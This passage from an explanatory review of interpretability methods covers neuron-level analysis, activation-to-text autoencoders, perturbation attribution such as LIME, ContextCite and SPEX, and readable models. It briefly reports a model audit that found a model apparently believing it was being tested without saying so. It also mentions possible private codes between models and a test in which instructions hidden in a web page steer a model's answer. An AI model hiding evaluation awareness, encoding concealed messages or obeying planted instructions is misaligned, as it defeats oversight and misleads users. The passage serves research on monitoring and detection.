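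Two other groups reached compatible conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder components. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in texts about a password-cracking program and texts about the Gospels, so it seems to mix unrelated concepts. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the study's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

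If these results hold up, researchers can study the model itself and avoid errors introduced by a stand-in. But a computation can be hard to follow even when each neuron in it is easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent related concepts.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply to Cammarata and Tigges, measured how this changes with size. It tested 23 models and counted the neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in prediction error at 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active part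 of their model untouched. Including that part, their model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. None of this tests Cammarata's 90%, which is about how many jobs a neuron has.

Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), discusses the choice of prompts. A main reason for looking inside models was to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations, and a description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not cover them. The BERT example already showed this on a small scale.

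Readable neurons haven't solved the difficulty with practical tasks either. When Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, they did about as well as trained methods at changing a model's behaviour.

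### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months and on new ways to describe models' cognition at different levels of abstraction.

Lindsey gives two reasons for the change, and neither is a loss of interest in model internals. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may become a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Investigators also need to know why a model took a harmful action, and the answer may depend on something the model never wrote out.

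One internal method translates activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods.

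Such checks are necessary because the training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The two models could in principle develop a private code, or use a false sentence that happens to carry the information needed for rebuilding. The descriptions still became more informative during training. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that monitor a model's activations directly.

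### Shared and separate faults

Most of the faults of perturbation-based explanations have a counterpart inside the model:

| Problem | Changing inputs | Studying internals |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural combinations | Pregnant men, half-masked photographs | "Or" at 0 while "and" is at 1 |
| Dependence on the comparison | Choice of reference applicant | Choice of the second text in a patch |
| Spare routes that hide an effect | Removing one feature at a time | Patching one unit at a time |
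| Stand-ins that differ from the model | LIME's linear fit | Sparse autoencoders, replacement models |
| Untested inputs | Rare behaviour that queries miss | Neurons that respond differently to new text |
| Same result for different computations | Always, if the outputs are the same | Avoidable, by patching |
| Many equally good explanations of one model | Not once the settings are fixed | Common for circuits in small networks |

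Unnatural combinations are harder to recognise inside a model. Anyone can see that a record of a pregnant man is unnatural, or a photograph with half of it blacked out, but an unnatural activation is a list of thousands of numbers, like any other activation. A researcher has to compare it with activations from normal runs, and the right comparison depends on how the rest of the network uses the activation.

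The dead-salmon problem is mainly a risk for internal methods because they involve so much searching. SHAP gives one number for each feature, but researchers studying a network's internals can choose among thousands of units, many layers and several ways to label the results. This makes it easier to find an explanation that fits by chance. Testing the explanation on new inputs and on randomised networks reduces this risk.

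Once an analyst has fixed the replacement values, there is only one correct set of Shapley values for the bank's applicant. Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, found tens of thousands of explanations for a network with six hidden units. But Shapley values avoid this ambiguity only because they don't describe the steps of the computation, so they can't show whether the bank is running the subtraction circuit or the addition circuit. An engineer who has both wiring diagrams can find out with a single patch.

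## When is querying a model from outside enough?

Suppose the bank's vendor replaces its scoring program with a neural network, and later replaces that with a language model that reads the whole application. An engineer who had traced the steps of the first program would have to start again each time. But an analyst who wants to know how the score changes when income falls to £20,000 could send the same queries to all three systems and compare the results.

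The main argument for model-agnostic methods is that they use only inputs and outputs, so they work on any kind of model. Nobody knows what kind of system will be in use in ten years, and detailed knowledge of how today's networks compute may not carry over to it. Queries also test the system as a whole, while an internal analysis usually covers one mechanism at a time. If a bank uses a vendor's model to score applicants, each score reflects all the mechanisms together, along with any rules the vendor has added around the model. The bank can also run the queries without the vendor's help.

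Methods that use a model's internals can also work across architectures. Activation patching works on any system whose intermediate values someone can save and overwrite. Its findings don't carry over to a new network, so the engineer would have to locate the unit for income again, but the analyst would also have to repeat the queries.

A more serious reply is that although queries test the whole system, they cover only the inputs someone has tried, which are a small part of those possible. Suppose a model scores employees by their income and self-employed people by their savings. An analyst who perturbs only employees' applications will find that savings have no effect, and may conclude that the model ignores them. An engineer who found the model's separate branch for self-employed people could work out which applications use it.

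### Explanations as idealised models

Even for the cases it covers, LIME's linear formula computes something different from the black box and sometimes gives different outputs. Some critics conclude that LIME rationalises the model's outputs rather than explaining them. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because scientists learn a great deal from models that are false in similar ways.

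One of Fleisher's examples is the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if its molecules didn't interact. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the law gives a pressure of about 1 bar, and so does the more accurate van der Waals equation. In a 0.25-litre container, the law gives 100 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 62. The law is still useful because chemists know roughly when its false assumption matters.

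Another example concerns vampire bats, which share blood with hungry neighbours. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists use a model of repeated exchanges between two bats. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No such population exists, but the model isolates the long-term benefit of returning favours.

Fleisher argues that LIME has the same virtues. Its formula is simple enough to follow, it marks unimportant features with a weight of zero, and it focuses on changes near the case being explained. On his account, people understand a decision if they grasp information about what causes it and can use that information. The loan applicant can use the fact that an income of £20,000 would have lowered her score by 40 points, even if she doesn't know how the program computes it.

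This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a simplified explanation must be worthless, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is good. Fleisher wants people to judge explanations as they judge scientific models, partly by their predictions, and concedes that successful uses may be rare so far. For instance, LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same decision.

Given several findings about LIME, the defence would fail in particular cases. The ideal gas law sets molecular interactions to zero, which is nearly correct where chemists use it, but LIME with five bins gave coefficients of zero to features that a linear model relied on. Chemists also know the law's limits, whereas LIME's users often don't know how far from the applicant its formula holds. Fleisher describes LIME as finding features for which a small change makes a significant difference, but the default version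 for tabular data doesn't do this and can give a large coefficient to a feature that no small change would affect.

One can test an explanation by using it to predict the model's output on a few new inputs and then querying the model. If the predictions fail, the explanation is wrong about those inputs. If they succeed, it's a useful simplification of the input-output function, but not of the network's internal steps, because the linear formula was never fitted to them.

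### Removing words from a prompt

Perturbation is harder to apply to language models, because removing words can change what the prompt asks. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to work out how long some workers need to finish a puzzle. The prompt gives the size of the puzzle and the workers' speeds in pieces per minute, asks for the answer in different units, and tells the model to report a smaller number than it calculates. The model answered 1 in all five attempts. The researchers then removed one part of the prompt at a time:

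| Part removed | Five new answers | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and workers' speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
| Request to convert the units | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| Instruction to report a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

Removing the figures needed for the calculation had little effect by this measure, but without them there is nothing to calculate, and the model apparently guessed a small number of hours, often 1. Removing the request for a conversion had a large effect because it changed the question. The percentages correctly describe the model's behaviour on the shortened prompts, but they are a poor guide to how it used each part of the original. Five attempts are also very few. Even if removing the last instruction changed the answer 45% of the time, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no change in five.

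An analyst can try to keep the text natural by replacing words instead of deleting them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes ReAGent, which replaces words with another language model's predictions. As with conditional replacement generally, if the surrounding text makes the missing word obvious, the other model will predict that same word, and the word will seem unimportant.

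Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead remove whole sentences, which usually leaves readable text. Their method explains how an answer depends on the documents in a prompt. It keeps or removes each sentence at random and records the probability $p$ that the model would give the original answer. After 32 to 256 such queries, it fits the formula

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i ,$$

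where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The logarithm turns a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number without limits, which suits a linear model better. The method uses Lasso for the fit, so most sentences get a score of zero.

Suppose two sentences in a report state the same fact. The model gives its answer with a probability of 90% if at least one of them is present, and 10% if both are missing. Removing either sentence alone doesn't change the probability, so both would seem irrelevant. Random removal sometimes takes out both, and a linear fit to the log-odds then gives each a score of 2.2 (slightly less with Lasso). The fit predicts 25% instead of 10% when both are missing, but it identifies the right sentences.

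Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two language models on question answering and news summaries. Even with 32 queries, it matched or beat scores based on the models' attention or gradients, on similarity of meaning, or on removing one sentence at a time. In one case, 32 queries were enough for a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite's scores also predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences, though the method is fitted to this kind of data.

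A test with planted instructions provides more independent evidence. An attacker can make a language model give a false answer by hiding an instruction in a web page. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential part of the prompt more than 95% of the time. But a high score means that a sentence influenced the answer, not that it supports the answer. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement as a result, ContextCite should give that sentence a high score.

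ContextCite needs the model's output probabilities, which a typical chatbot user doesn't have, so *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) ran it on a local server. For services that return only text, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to measure how much the generated text deteriorates.

The number of queries matters too. *Tokengeist* (2026) reports that each use of ContextCite took 64 runs of the model, while scores computed from attention took one. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of removing each word separately, with a number of runs that depends on the accuracy required but not on the length of the prompt. They prove that no method of the same general kind can do much better. But their guarantee assumes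 that the model responds smoothly as words fade out, and their method needs the model's gradients and control over its attention, so it relies on access to the model's internals to measure more quickly how inputs affect outputs.

### Interactions among many inputs

Scores for single words can also hide how words work together. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". With "never" hidden, the sentence becomes a complaint. Suppose a model that rates reviews gives these scores:

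| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither "never" nor "fails" | 0 |
| Only "never" | −2 |
| Only "fails" | −2 |
| Both | 2 |

Each word has a Shapley value of 1, so both look mildly positive. But removing either one lowers the score by 4.

SPEX describes the score as a sum of contributions from sets of words. If $S$ is the set of words kept, then

$$f(S)=\sum_T(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),$$

where $F(T)$ is the strength of the set $T$ and $|S\cap T|$ is the number of its words that are visible. In the example, the pair has a strength of 1.5, and each single word has a strength of −0.5, as does the empty set. The pair therefore matters three times as much as either word.

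A text of 100 words has about 79 million sets of up to five words, too many to test one by one. Usually only a few of these sets matter, so SPEX can find them with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. Switching a word between hidden and visible reverses the sign of the contribution from every set that contains it. The pattern of reversals shows which words belong to an important set, and the code recovers this pattern without switching every word separately.

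Kang and colleagues applied SPEX, which finds interactions between inputs, to texts with up to about 1,000 inputs. Earlier interaction methods could handle about 20. SPEX predicted the models' outputs on randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. In one text of 128 sentences, the group of three that SPEX rated most important was the same three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

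But SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this by a factor of ten. They noticed that when a large set of words matters, its smaller subsets usually matter too. Boosted decision trees learn this pattern well, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model's outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. On four datasets, it was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a Lasso fit like ContextCite's, which stopped improving as the number of queries grew. All of these results concern faithfulness to the input-output function. Butler and colleagues present the method as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter before other research examines how the model computes with them.

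An example with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shows why that further research is necessary. Kang and colleagues gave it a changed version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading *away* from five people and pulling a lever might strain a muscle. Asked whether "You should not pull the lever" is true, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX attributed it to the combined effect of both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever".

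Kang and colleagues suggest the model may be too closely fitted to the famous version of the puzzle. This is plausible, but the interaction only shows that the words have a joint effect. An analyst could test the explanation from outside by describing the same situation with a runaway cart and a switch. If the model then answered correctly, the familiar wording would be the likely cause of the error. The analyst would have to look inside the model to find out whether it retrieves a memorised answer or reasons badly about the new situation.

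### Models simple enough to read

The bank could have avoided most of these difficulties if the vendor had disclosed its original scoring rule, which fits in a few lines. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that critical decisions should use only models that people can understand directly, such as short decision trees. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the reasoning behind this view: black boxes are too risky because nobody can guarantee that an explanation of one is faithful. A readable model needs no separate explanation, because reading it shows both its input-output function and its computation.

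Rudin argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones. *how transparency changed over time* gives a technical reason. If many different models predict almost equally well, some of them are probably simple. The Rashomon effect, which makes rankings of features unstable, would then help anyone looking for a readable model. This is a reason to search for one, but it doesn't prove that one exists, since retraining a large image network may produce thousands of equally accurate networks that nobody can read.

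For many tasks, such as translating a novel or recognising a face, nobody knows of a model that is simple enough to read and performs well. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* calls a restriction to interpretable models "often a severe limitation", though it accepts that they are sometimes equally accurate. Madsen and colleagues add that companies often lack the expertise to build special models and use ready-made ones instead.

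Some models are also only partly readable. Madsen and colleagues describe networks that answer a question by running a visible sequence of steps, such as finding items, filtering them and choosing the largest number. But each step is a neural network and may not do what its name suggests. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questions whether even linear models are interpretable. A linear model with 500 correlated features would be hard to understand from its coefficients.

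*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests that work on sparse networks, like those of Gao and colleagues, could lead to an interpretable GPT-1. That would be a major achievement, but GPT-1 is a 2018 language model far weaker than the ones people use today. For now, Rudin's advice is most useful for tables of data, which include many credit, medical and criminal justice records. A bank that can get nearly the same accuracy from a readable model has little reason to buy a black box.

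Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, also favour readable models, but put more weight on having experts check a system's predictions against real outcomes. They argue that a perfectly faithful substitute would make the original model readable, so any substitute for a true black box must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This is a fair warning about LIME, but it doesn't apply to a single query, which doesn't replace the model. Checking outcomes is the best way to find out whether a model is accurate, but it doesn't show a rejected applicant what to change, and the outcome of a loan may not be known for years.

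### Matching questions to methods

Whether outside access is enough depends on what someone needs to know:

| Question | Suitable evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Would changing this input change this decision? | The output for the changed input | Queries |
| Does the model use a proxy? | Differences between groups, and the effect of changing the suspected feature | Queries, and data on who belongs to each group |
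| Which internal step produced the answer? | Patching, with controls | Internal values that the researcher can change |
| What will it do on untested inputs? | Random tests for similar inputs, and predictions from the mechanism for new ones | Queries, and usually internals |

Querying the model directly is better than any attribution for finding out how a particular change to the input affects one decision. If the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, as a language model's often do, the analyst has to repeat both the original and the changed query. With text, rewriting a phrase is usually more informative than deleting it, because rewriting leaves the question in the prompt unchanged.

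Attributions are more useful when nobody knows which feature to suspect. Madsen and colleagues imagine a hiring model whose explanation highlights the word "woman" in a chess club's name on an applicant's CV. A recruiter could then change the club's name on many CVs and see whether the recommendations change. To find out whether the model disadvantages women overall, the recruiter also has to compare its recommendations for men and women, and Madsen and colleagues note that such data may be hard for employers to obtain.

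Some unfair rules involve no protected group. Madsen and colleagues cite a hospital that accepted only people with programming experience for jobs entering patient data. A standard fairness test wouldn't look for this, but an attribution might reveal it. Outside methods can thus show that a model responds to a proxy, but not whether a language model first infers an applicant's sex from the CV and then uses it, because that depends on the model's internal steps. To test this, a researcher would have to find where the model represents sex and change that representation without changing the CV. A company that buys its model from a vendor would need the vendor's cooperation to do so.

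Untested inputs are the hardest case. Random tests bound the error rate only for applications like those in the sample, and next year's applicants may be different. An account of the mechanism can suggest which inputs to test, as it did with Gao and colleagues' long lists, but it may be incomplete, so the analyst still has to check its predictions with queries.

When a model is fully readable, reading it shows which outputs are possible, so no queries are needed. For example, anyone who has read the bank's original scoring rule knows that every possible applicant will score 40, 50, 60 or 90.
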